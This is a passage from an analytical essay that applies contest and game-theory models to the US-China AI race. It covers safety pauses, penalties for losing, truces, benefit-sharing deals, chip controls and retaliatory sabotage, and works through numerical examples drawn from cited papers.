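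There is some experimental evidence that people gamble when they fall behind, but it comes from a game without a shared catastrophe. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, players repeatedly chose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Humans Are More Diverse*, for which they had language models play the same game. The more unsafe steps the winner had taken, the more likely they were to lose everything they had earned. The loser kept their earnings regardless of how many unsafe steps they had taken, and no player's unsafe steps could hurt anyone else. A player who was behind could therefore speed up at no risk unless they went on to win. A shared catastrophe would give them more reason to be careful, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a country would behave.

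### When the loser's system is dangerous too

A developer that loses the race will probably still have a powerful AI system, which might cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's.

Suppose both count equally and the developers keep their choices from the table above. An even race still has a 78 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 1 now reduces that only to 40 percent, instead of 9 percent, because most of the remaining danger comes from the follower.

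Developers would probably take less care if overall safety depended on both of them, because each could rely partly on the other's precautions, much as countries rely on one another to cut carbon emissions. If neither knows how capable it is and enmity is 0.9, the formula in Emery and colleagues implies that each takes 45 percent less care than it would if only the winner's safety mattered.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that the danger depends entirely on the least restrained system. If a developer restricts its AI more than its rival does, it lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it does better to loosen its restrictions to match. Whenever developers settle on definite choices, they therefore all choose the same level of restraint, and how strict that level can be depends only on the developer that most wants to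 win. Doubling the contest's decisiveness doubles the risk that this developer will accept for a slight gain in power. No developer in the model has a head start, so it doesn't test the effect of a lead. But if the danger does depend on the least restrained system, a leader that uses its lead to make its own AI safer is still exposed to the danger from a careless follower.

The size of that problem depends on what happens after the leader finishes. Gan's main results assume that once the first country finishes developing its AI, neither country's program poses any further danger. The winner might, for example, use its AI to defend against the other country's. Gan also calculates the risk if each country's program stays dangerous until that country finishes its own AI.

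| What the countries do | Catastrophe risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if both programs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The same two-year pause leaves a 7 percent risk in one case and a 79 percent risk in the other. Like Gan's other numbers, these come from an illustrative scenario, but the difference is so large that it would probably remain if the inputs changed. If the follower carries on to the end, a 12-month pause by the leader reduces the risk by only about 5 percentage points, even though it appears to remove most of the danger.

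Some of the risk in the right-hand column comes from Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If the follower matched the leader's full-speed rate, the leader's 12-month pause would leave a 62 percent risk instead of 94 percent. If the follower still learned at half that rate but also adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk would be 47 percent.

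So if both programs will finish, giving the follower the leader's safety research may do more good than slowing it down by a month or two. Better security at American labs is one policy for widening a lead, because it would keep training methods from reaching Chinese labs. But if it also kept safety methods from reaching them, it could make the follower's system more dangerous.

It is hard to justify assuming that winning the race ends the danger. For an American win to do so, the United States would have to neutralize the risk from a nuclear-armed rival's AI program as soon as it finished its own, or persuade China to stop or to adopt American safety methods. Any of these might happen, but winning would not guarantee them.

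### How far a lead could slow the leader

At best, an enormous lead would let the leader act as though it had no rival. The model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can be used to work out how safe that would be. In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. Every advance of the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk ends once both stop.

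A lone developer would continue as long as another month of work raised its profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of disaster. For example, it would continue if a month added 5 percent to profits and carried a 3 percent risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in a two-firm race where each firm can see at once whether the other has stopped, the frontier always advances at least as far as a lone developer would take it. This follows from their assumption that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage a firm gains from its own progress.

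They also find an upper limit, the point at which a firm would stop even if it knew its rival would never advance again. A firm that reaches that point can safely stop, because its rival will see this and stop as well.

For example, suppose the firms divide a market according to capability, and each month's lead raises the ratio of their shares by about 10 percent. Suppose also that the monthly chance of disaster starts at zero and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each month of development. Under the formulas, a firm whose rival never began development would stop after about 16 months, having run a total risk of 12 percent. Two active rivals might continue for as long as 50 months, with a total risk of 71 percent. A big enough lead could therefore reduce the risk a lot in this example, but not below 12 percent. Reducing it further would require something that changed the leader's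 own calculation, such as a law or a tax.

If a rival's progress has no effect on the percentage gain from one's own, the lower and upper limits coincide. Both firms then stop where one would have stopped alone, so removing a rival achieves nothing. However, if each firm is slow to find out whether the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A lead could then prevent far more danger. The firms in this model start level, so the most a lead could achieve is to make development stop where a lone developer would stop, and an actual lead might achieve much less.

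In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume, and they assume that safety research advances at a fixed pace. The frontier is dangerous only while it is ahead of what safety research can handle. They compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which the leader usually slows down until the follower catches up. The two firms then advance together no faster than safety research does.

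Which pattern can last depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which racing exposes the firms to disaster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't keep to the pace of safety research permanently.
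- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

When α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

Neither cutoff depends on the size of the lead, but in the middle range a wider lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. Once the leader reaches the limit of what safety research can handle, it can either keep to the pace of that research, which avoids all danger but lets the follower catch up, or race on and keep its lead. With a hazard of 0.9 and the values Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their examples, their formulas imply that a leader earning 1.35 times as much as the follower does better to slow down. A leader earning more than about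 2.4 times as much does better to race forever than to let the follower catch up, because it has more to lose.

This is the reverse of what happens in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where a leader can use its advantage to be safer and still win. Here, a leader that is careful loses its position. Whether it slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do as well as on the size of the gap. Even the leader that earns only 1.35 times as much won't slow down if it expects the follower to keep racing after drawing level, since it would lose its lead and gain only a short period of safety.

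### Whether a shared loss cancels out

In most of these models, developers take more care when a disaster would be worse. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared disaster may not affect the decision to race.

Suppose two countries could each deploy an AI system, and the first to do so would win a prize worth V unless the system caused a disaster. Deployment costs 10, the chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and a disaster would do 1,000 in damage to each country. On average, going first is worth 0.8V − 200 − 10, and going second is worth −200 because the disaster strikes that country as well. The 200 cancels out, so going first is better whenever V is above 12.5.

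But a country expects to gain from deployment only if V is above 262.5. Between 12.5 and 262.5, it deploys even though it expects to lose, because it would lose even more if its rival went first. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If the damage from the disaster were 2,000 instead, the range would extend to 512.5, so a worse disaster doesn't deter anyone and leads countries to deploy at an expected loss in more cases.

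The algebra is correct, but it compares only going first with going second, as though one country had to deploy now. If both waited, neither would lose anything, and both could spend the time on safety research. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster would outweigh the first mover's advantage. Tan replies that they study the period before a race begins, and that once it is under way, each side has to take the other's acceleration as given. That assumption is least likely to hold when the lead is wide, because a follower that is years behind has nothing to deploy. Tan accepts that if monitoring confirmed the rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader could go back to weighing the danger against the benefits.

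The cancellation also requires both countries' systems to be equally safe. Suppose V is 100 and the follower could overtake the leader only by rushing out a system with a 40 percent chance of disaster. Rushing would be worth 60 − 400 − 10, or −350, compared with −200 for letting the leader go first. The follower would therefore hold back unless the loss from a disaster were below 250. So the size of a disaster can deter a follower that knows it must be less safe to win.

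The threat of a worse disaster can also make countries keener to go first, if each thinks its own system is the safer one and wants to save the world from the other's mistakes. Tan calls this the savior's trap, and cites AI company leaders who have justified joining the race on these grounds. A wider lead wouldn't remove the belief, but it would give the leading country less reason to rush.

Tan also expects that near the end of a race, a follower that sees its rival about to deploy may launch an unsafe system in self-defense. In the example above, it would do so only if losing harmed it beyond missing the prize, so the risk of such a launch depends on how severe that harm would be.

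### Who is willing to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but its win carries no risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and C is how bad a catastrophe is on the same scale, so if C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

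A lead makes the leader more willing to join a mutual pause and the follower less willing. Suppose the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins. In an even race, each state is willing to pause if the other does, as long as C is at least 1.6. If one state leads and would win 88 percent of the time when both pause, it would join a mutual pause however small C was, because racing would raise its chance of winning only to 97 percent. The follower would join only if C was at least 3.6, because racing while the leader paused would raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent.

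| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Outcome and risk in an even race | Outcome and risk with a wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (15%) | Both race (15%) |
| 2 | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Leader pauses, follower races (6%) |
| 4 | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) |

When C is 4, the lead clearly helps. In an even race, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. With a wide lead, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. When C is 2, the lead helps if the states would otherwise have raced. But evenly matched states might have agreed to pause, and in that case the lead does harm, because a follower that is well behind would refuse the agreement.

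Roussel and colleagues call the case in which the leader pauses and the follower races "Subversion." The 6 percent risk in this case depends on the race ending when one state wins, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. If the follower finished its own system even after losing, the risk would go back up to 15 percent, however careful the leader had been.

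## When losing carries a penalty

Discouragement depends on the follower being able to quit without losing anything more. A country that quit an AI race might still lose more, because the winner could use its AI to take over the loser's export markets or threaten it militarily. Such a loss, on top of missing the prize, is called a loser penalty. Unlike a shared catastrophe, it does not harm the winner.

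The effect of a penalty for losing depends greatly on whether quitting avoids it. A lab that borrows heavily to compete may go bankrupt if it loses, but it can avoid that risk by staying out of the race. A country that fears domination by the winner can't avoid it by staying out, so the fear gives it a reason to compete.

### Penalties that quitting avoids

*Carrots and Sticks* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2010) compares contests that participants can leave with ones they can't. Participants know their own ability but not their rivals'. The best performer wins a prize, and the worst may be penalized.

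Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100, and each one's ability is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. By the paper's formulas, total effort is 33.3 without a penalty for losing. If both have to compete, a penalty of 40 raises total effort to 46.7. If they can stay out, the same penalty lowers it to 30.2, because anyone in the bottom 40 percent of ability doesn't enter. Smaller penalties can still raise effort when contestants can stay out. A penalty of 16 raises it the most, to 36.

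Thomas and Wang (2013), in *Optimal Punishment in Contests with Endogenous Entry*, find that even a small penalty often reduces total effort if there is a limit to how weak a contestant can be. The weakest contestants drop out, those in the middle try less hard because they now expect to face only stronger rivals, and the strongest work harder to avoid coming last. With three potential contestants and a prize of 100, a penalty of 4 keeps away the weakest fifth, and a penalty of 25 the weakest half. The best performer's effort can rise while the total falls, so the risk of bankruptcy might reduce spending on AI and still speed up progress at the frontier.

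A penalty that Ben can avoid by staying out also discourages him further in the contest with Ana. Suppose he loses 40 if he competes and fails. When Ana has a head start of 40, this penalty lowers total effort in the all-pay auction from 60 to 54.9.

### Penalties that quitting does not avoid

Now suppose Ben loses 40 whenever Ana gets the commission, even if he did no work on a design. Perhaps she would use the fame to take his existing clients. Ana faces no such loss if Ben gets it. Winning instead of losing is therefore worth 140 to Ben and 100 to Ana.

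With no head start, Ben is now the stronger contestant, because he would spend up to 140 to win and Ana only up to 100. He spends 50 on average. Ana stays out two times in seven and spends 35.7 on average. Total effort is 85.7, less than the 100 that two equal contestants would spend.

Giving Ana a head start makes this contest more equal. Ben first has to match her old drawings, and above that point the two compete exactly as they did before. For a head start a of up to 40,

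total effort = 85.7 + a.

At 40 they are evenly matched, since each could afford to reach a score of 140. Total effort is then 125.7, more than twice the 60 they would spend if Ben had nothing to fear. Only beyond 40 does a larger head start begin to discourage anyone. The formula then becomes

total effort = (140 − a)²/280 + (140² − a²)/200,

where the first part is Ana's spending and the second is Ben's.

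| Ana's head start | Ana's average spending | Ben's average spending | Total effort | Total effort without the penalty | Chance that Ana wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7 | 50 | 85.7 | 100 | 36% |
| 20 | 35.7 | 70 | 105.7 | 80 | 36% |
| 40 | 35.7 | 90 | 125.7 | 60 | 36% |
| 60 | 22.9 | 80 | 102.9 | 40 | 43% |
| 80 | 12.9 | 66 | 78.9 | 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 5.7 | 48 | 53.7 | 0 | 66% |

Total effort doesn't fall below its starting level of 85.7 until the lead passes about 74, and it doesn't reach zero until the lead is 140. A government that widened its lead from 0 to 40 would see total effort rise and might conclude that it should widen the lead further, which would be right only if it could get most of the way to 100.

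Setting Ben back by 40 doesn't slow progress here either. He spends 40 more to make up the loss, and the better plans average 61.9, the same as without the setback. Without the penalty, the same setback cuts the frontier from 66.7 to 28.8.

A cost handicap works better, provided it is large. If Ben's costs rise by 40 percent, the two are evenly matched, total effort climbs to 120 and the frontier rises from 61.9 to 66.7. If his costs double, total effort is 84, almost the same as with no handicap, but the frontier drops to 43.2. Ben wants to win as much as before but gets less for his money. A chip ban can slow a rival that fears losing without discouraging it, although it slows such a rival less than one with nothing to fear.

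The rise in total effort depends on the contest being decisive. In a lottery contest, a head start of 40 reduces total effort from 58.3 to 34.8 despite Ben's fear, because Ana stops working and relies on her old drawings. Ben's effort is 34 without the head start and slightly more with it, so the whole reduction comes from Ana. If the leader has other reasons to keep working, the head start doesn't reduce total effort.

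Someone who would be harmed by losing may still do better not to compete. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) studies a market in which buyers will pay extra to keep an object away from a rival. It finds that some buyers do best by staying out, even though this doesn't protect them from the harm of a rival getting the object. In the all-pay auction, Ben also gives up when the head start reaches 140, but each extra unit of harm he expects from losing raises that threshold by one unit.

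### When a bigger lead makes losing worse

So far the penalty has stayed at 40 however far ahead Ana is. But in an AI race, a rival that is a month ahead may be a nuisance, while one that is five years ahead may be able to dictate terms. If so, a wider lead makes the follower less likely to win and also makes losing worse.

Suppose both sides face the penalty, and it rises by λ for each unit of Ana's head start. Winning instead of losing is worth 100 + λa to each of them. In the all-pay auction, total effort is the value of winning minus the head start:

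total effort = 100 + λa − a.

If λ is 0, a head start of 40 reduces total effort to 60, as before. If λ is 0.5, total effort falls only to 80. If λ is 1, the two effects cancel, and total effort stays at 100 however large the lead. Above 1, each increase in the lead increases total effort.

In a lottery contest where both sides face the penalty, small leads reduce total effort until λ reaches 2. If only the follower faces it, this threshold falls to about two-thirds, because the follower's fear of the penalty then also makes up for some of its weakness.

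The penalty need not rise at a steady rate. If it were a²/100, where a is the head start, total effort would fall from 100 to 75 as the head start grew to 50, then rise back to 100 as it reached 100. A moderate lead would therefore slow the race, but widening it too far would undo the effect. If instead the harm has a ceiling, because a country can only be dominated so much, a large enough lead would eventually discourage the follower again.

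The harm might also depend on the gap at the end of the race rather than at the start. The follower would then benefit from every step that narrowed the gap, even with no hope of winning. If a unit of progress costs the follower $1 billion and spares it more than $1 billion in harm, the follower gains by continuing, however far behind it is.

### Would a country far ahead in AI dominate its rival?

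How high λ is for the United States and China depends on what a large lead would let the leader do. Nobody has measured this, and people who have thought about it disagree.

The best argument for a high λ is that a lead in AI may help the leader extend it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describe races with "momentum," in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. In their illustration, AI that is 5 percent better than a rival's might bring an extra 5 percent of world output, but AI that is 10 percent better might bring 20 percent, so the second five points would add three times as much as the first. They think this model fits AI if advanced systems speed up economic or military growth and the leader reinvests the gains.

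*Decisive Economic Advantage* uses a model from the research organization RAND to study a similar process between two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it and how much hardware they have. It is used to find when economic feedback would turn a temporary lead into a lasting limit on the rival's ability to compete. A country might get such an advantage by deploying AI more widely and building more infrastructure, even if its best AI systems were no better than its rival's. The follower would have only a short time to respond. A country that believed this would have more reason to spend heavily as it fell behind. These results describe how such a competition could work and aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out allies and other countries, which might help a follower resist.

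The best argument for a low λ is that a better model isn't enough to conquer another country. Bauschard points out that a country can lead in cyberattacks, robotics, manufacturing or weapons without leading in the others. Armed drones also require minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units to operate them. A lead matters if it gives one side an ability that the other can't counter and that lasts after the next model comes out. China's nuclear weapons would also probably still strongly deter an invasion even if American AI were years ahead. China might then lose money and influence because of an American lead without its survival being threatened, and the penalty would level off.

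China's effort, though, depends more on how bad Beijing believes losing would be than on how bad it would actually be. American arguments for staying ahead give Beijing reason to fear a severe penalty. Bauschard quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would put projects tied to the Communist Party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies." Chinese officials who accept that reasoning would expect an American lead to let the United States dominate China militarily. The United States could promise not to exploit a future advantage, but such a promise is hard to believe, especially from a government that says it needs the advantage for security.

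So the people setting China's AI budget may well believe that λ is close to 1 or above it, even if nuclear weapons would limit the real damage. If they do, a wider American lead won't discourage them.

### Why near-equals might call off the race

A penalty for losing also gives both sides a reason to stop. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. Someone who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, might sensibly run. Two people who start side by side should agree to cancel the race if they can. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States has more reason to cooperate when China seems to be catching up.

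The all-pay auction supports this. Suppose Ana and Ben would each lose 40 if the other won, and canceling the contest would leave both at zero. If they compete with no head start, they use up so much effort that each ends up 40 worse off on average, so both would rather cancel. If Ana has a head start of size a, her average result from competing is a − 40, while Ben's remains −40, so she agrees to cancel only if her head start is less than 40.

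The value of the prize doesn't affect Ana's decision, because both would spend more on a more valuable prize until the extra value was gone. The harm from losing does affect it, and if that harm rose to 100, she would agree to cancel with any head start below 100. Ben could still pay her to cancel when her head start is between 40 and 80, but above 80 he can't offer enough. With a head start of 60, for example, she expects a profit of 20 from competing, and Ben would pay up to 40 to avoid competing.

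*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a seller whose buyers fear one another. If the harm from a rival's purchase is large enough, the seller does best by collecting payments and keeping the weapon.

The case for canceling is weaker when luck matters. In a lottery contest between equals, competing would leave Ana and Ben each only 5 worse off than canceling, and they would prefer to compete if the penalty were below about 33.

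A more serious objection is that equality makes a truce valuable but also makes the race most intense if the truce fails. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. Their paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, is the journal version of the draft on information hazards and repeats its warning about close rivals. Equality can have both effects, because evenly matched rivals have the most reason to agree not to race and, if they can't agree, the most reason to race hard.

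Goldstein and Salib also argue that evenly matched countries gain little from each extra investment, since small leads are worth little and the rival can match them. This is hard to reconcile with their footrace, where the margin of victory doesn't matter and a little extra speed matters most when the runners are level. If AI has momentum instead, a small lead brings little benefit, so equals wouldn't race very hard even without an agreement. The United States and China can't be in both situations at once, and they need a truce much more in the footrace.

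Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory to make a truce last. It would have one American and one Chinese chief executive, and the two countries would have equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier, so that neither country gained much by working alone. Inspectors could then focus on whether anyone had built something better instead of watching every AI project in both countries. The plan is ambitious for two governments that restrict each other's technology, and a country with a comfortable lead would have the least reason to join.

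### Paying the follower to stand aside

Ana might prefer to keep the commission and pay Ben not to compete for it. If he doesn't compete, he loses 40, the same as his average loss from competing, so any payment leaves him better off. Ana would get 100 instead of a − 40, so she would pay up to 140 − a. With a head start of 40, she would pay up to 100.

Paying Ben to stay out works less well if the contest lasts for years, because Ana keeps drawing while he stands aside. Once her head start has grown to 100, she would pay at most 40 to keep him out, and at 140 she would pay nothing, because he could no longer threaten her. Ben can foresee this, so he has reason to start drawing again while he still poses a threat. Ana can foresee that too, so she has less reason to start paying him. Giving him all the money at the beginning doesn't help, since he could take it and compete anyway.

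*The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, offers a way around this. The follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader keeps sharing other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't making bombs.

Sharing technology can work where payments fail because it preserves the follower's ability to resume the race. Suppose Ana passes on enough of her new drawings each year to hold her head start at 40. If she stopped, Ben could rejoin the race as strong a rival as he was at the start, so keeping him out is still worth 100 to her, and she has as much reason to share in the tenth year as in the first.

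*The IAEA Solution* finds that when winning matters a lot, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead expects to win without a deal, so it has little reason to share. A follower that is almost level has a good chance of winning and wants more than the leader can offer. In a lottery contest between equals, for example, Ben expects to lose 5 by competing and 40 by standing aside, so he would refuse any drawings worth less than 35 to him. The deal doesn't need either side to monitor the other perfectly.

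This creates another problem for a policy of widening a lead as far as possible. If the gap is small, widening it somewhat might make the follower willing to settle. If it is already wide enough, going further could remove the leader's reason to offer anything. (A wider gap also gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, as Gan found, so the best gap for an agreement may be larger than this model implies.)

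The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. But the treaty let five countries, including China, keep their weapons. The treaty is therefore better evidence that leaders can exchange benefits for restraint with countries well behind them than that they can do so with a major rival. Even sharing safety methods has been difficult. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War, but *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) finds that the overall record of sharing such technology is mixed.

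The two sides could also agree to reduce the penalty for losing. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to share the winner's gains. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, certain clauses could in theory guarantee full safety and leave every developer better off. Developers in the model gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

In the contest where Ana and Ben each fear a loss of 40, suppose the winner has to give the loser 30 of the prize. The winner now keeps 70 and the loser ends up only 10 worse off, so winning is worth 80 more than losing, down from 140. Total effort in an even race also falls from 140 to 80, the same drop that a head start of 60 would produce. Unlike a wider lead, sharing the prize reduces effort without making either side more afraid of losing.

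A promise to share the winner's gains works only if the loser trusts the winner to keep it. A court could enforce such a promise between two American companies, but not against a country whose AI had made it dominant. The more dominant the follower expects the winner to be, the less reason it has to trust the promise. Governments are also interested in sharing AI for other reasons. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Trump administration officials have promoted access to American AI abroad as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. Sharing with everyone except the main rival would not reduce that rival's fear of losing, and could increase it.

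## When rivals can sabotage each other

Nobody had to pay for the fire that destroyed some of Ben's drawings in an earlier example, but a government has to pay to set its rival back on purpose. Contest theorists call such spending sabotage, even when it is open and legal. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gurtler, 2013) counts raising a rival's cost of effort and denying it access to resources as sabotage, and compute denial does both.

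Total effort should therefore include the cost of compute denial, along with what each side spends on its own progress. That cost includes enforcement and chipmakers' lost sales. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay opposed to American chip controls, puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. The follower can also respond with its own sabotage.

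### Who attacks whom

Research on sabotage between rivals began with office politics. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, studied workers whose pay depends on how they compare with their colleagues. These workers can get ahead by working harder or by making their colleagues do worse, and a bigger reward for winning encourages both. Narrowing the pay gap reduces sabotage, but also honest effort. Sharing the gains from AI would have a similar effect on countries.

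Amegashie's (2013) overview, also called *Sabotage in Contests*, describes a model that resembles a contest with chip bans. Two contestants can raise each other's costs before competing in a lottery contest. If the prize is small, neither does. Once the prize passes a certain size, productive effort stops growing and any further effort goes into sabotage. Higher stakes in AI might therefore lead to more blocking of rivals rather than more research.

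In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) finds that sabotage is most attractive when there are few contestants. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are architects competing for a commission. If Cara ruins Ana's drawings, Ben benefits as much as Cara does without doing anything. With ten architects, each would rather leave the sabotage to someone else. Two rival countries therefore have more reason to sabotage each other than half a dozen competing labs do. Konrad also finds that the possibility of sabotage can raise total effort.

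The strongest contestant usually attracts the most sabotage. If Cara expects Ana to beat Ben, Cara can win only by beating Ana, so she gains nothing by damaging Ben's plans. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) finds that more capable employees face more sabotage, and that the most capable may not have the best chance of promotion. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2007) finds that sabotage evens out the chances of winning when there are at least three contestants.

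That reasoning applies only when a saboteur can choose among rivals, and in a two-sided race there is only one. The stronger side can still attract more sabotage, though. The published version of Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey (2015) describes a model in which weaker contestants gain less from honest effort and turn to sabotage instead. Data from German soccer fit that model.

There are exceptions. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) finds an equilibrium in knockout contests in which only the most able contestant uses sabotage, because it has the most to gain from choosing whom it meets later. The United States may be in a similar position when it restricts a follower's chips. In contests between teams, the best target can be the other side's weakest member. An AI industry is more like a team than an individual, since it depends on chip factories, power companies and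 mines. A rival might therefore put pressure on a vulnerable supplier rather than on the best lab.

A wide gap can also reduce sabotage. Brown and Chowdhury studied 9,646 British horse races and found more interference between riders in handicap races, which are more evenly matched. In Spanish soccer, referees sent players off less often when one team was well ahead. In both sports, attacking an opponent is worth less when it is unlikely to change the result.

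### What the follower can gain

Suppose Ana has a head start of 40 in the all-pay auction for a commission worth 100. Ben makes an average profit of zero. Before the contest starts, he gets a chance to damage her drawings.

If Ben sets Ana back by 20, her lead falls to 20, her profit falls from 40 to 20, and total effort rises from 60 to 80. Ben wouldn't pay anything for this, because the closer contest makes him spend more on drawings, so his average profit is still zero.

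If Ben sets his rival back by 70, he leads by 30, which is worth 30 to him. If the sabotage takes 20 in effort, he gains 10 overall. Total effort, including the sabotage, rises from 60 to 90, yet the frontier slows, with the better plans falling from 68.8 to 37.6 when measured from Ben's starting point.

A wider lead would protect Ana. If she started 60 ahead, the same sabotage would put Ben only 10 ahead, less than the 20 it costs him. In a lottery contest, though, Ben can profit from sabotage without taking the lead. With Ana 40 ahead, setting her back by 10 would raise his average profit from 13.5 to 20.5.

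In the all-pay auction where each architect loses 40 if the other wins, even if they have quit, Ben would pay up to 40 to have the contest canceled, as before. But setting Ana back by 70 would be worth only 30 to him.

| Ana's head start | Ben's average spending on drawings | Most Ben would pay to end the contest | What Ana would lose if it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.3 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 47.1 | 40 | 40 |
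| 120 | 18.6 | 40 | 80 |
| 140 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

As Ana's lead grows, Ben spends less on drawings but will pay just as much to end the contest. At a lead of 140 he has given up drawing and would pay only for sabotage. A lead can therefore move the follower's effort from progress to sabotage, and anyone who looked only at the follower's research budget would think the policy had worked.

Ana also has more to protect as her lead grows, so she has reason to spend more on security. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that economists have hardly studied such spending, although it can be large. They cite a 2005 report that American firms spent 8 to 24 percent of their IT budgets on data security.

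When only Ben would suffer from losing, even small acts of sabotage benefit him. If Ana is 40 units ahead, each unit he sets her back saves him one unit on average, until they are level. A country that fears losing more than its rival does has the most reason to interfere.

### Why the leader keeps paying for denial

Without a penalty for losing, Ana's average profit in the all-pay auction equals her head start, so each extra unit of lead is worth one unit to her. She will keep setting Ben back as long as each extra unit costs her less than that, until her lead reaches 100 and he no longer competes.

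Suppose it costs her 0.75 to set Ben back by one unit. Widening her lead from 40 to 100 then costs 45. Neither draws anything after that, so spending on drawings falls from 60 to zero, but total effort falls only to 45. If each unit cost 0.95, total effort would fall only to 57. When denial costs nearly as much as it is worth to the leader, spending on denial replaces spending on progress and total effort barely falls.

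A chip ban is closer to raising Ben's costs, and each doubling of those costs is worth less to Ana than the last. If they start level, the first doubling is worth 50 to her, the second 25 and the third 12.5. A leader that paid the full cost of its controls would eventually stop tightening them, but a government might go further because chipmakers bear much of the cost.

### Denial in return

Suppose Ana doubles Ben's costs and he responds by doubling hers. They are equal again, which removes the discouragement, so total effort rises from 50 back to 100 and Ana's profit falls from 50 to zero. The frontier is still much lower than without any denial, because each unit of progress now costs both of them twice as much. The better plans average 33.3, compared with 29.2 when only Ben's costs had doubled and 66.7 before either of them interfered.

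So retaliation defeats a policy that aims to cut spending, but not one that aims only to slow progress. If Ana can foresee retaliation, she also loses her reason to start. Ben has less reason to retaliate, because in the all-pay auction he earns nothing on average whether he retaliates or not. In a lottery contest, retaliating would raise his average profit from 11.1 to 25.

China can also withhold supplies from its rivals, because it refines many of the minerals used in chips, batteries and magnets. The Cairo Review reports that by May 2025 it had responded to American controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race* describes much broader rules that China's commerce ministry announced that October. Under these rules, China claimed jurisdiction over any product with as little as 0.1 percent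 Chinese heavy rare-earth content, wherever it was made. It also restricted exports of the know-how for processing rare earths and making magnets.

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the United States can cut off China's access to current chips, while China can make future chips much harder to build. A mineral shortage would take longer to hurt American chip supplies than a chip ban would take to hurt Chinese labs, and would also hurt carmakers and other industries outside the AI race.

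Froman considers three possible motives for China's rules: slowing American AI, gaining something to trade away, and gaining leverage over other disputes such as Taiwan. If China wanted something to trade, it might never fully enforce the rules, but they could still deter further American controls. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in laboratory experiments, people sabotage less when the victim can identify them and retaliate. But when victims can also face retaliation for responding, the damage can escalate. President Trump threatened new tariffs within about a day of China's announcement.

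### When a follower might attack

A country that can't win the race or accept losing it might use force to stop it. Political scientists have studied the more general problem of a country attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that such wars can happen even when both sides would prefer a deal, because the rising country can't commit to honoring the deal once it is stronger. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

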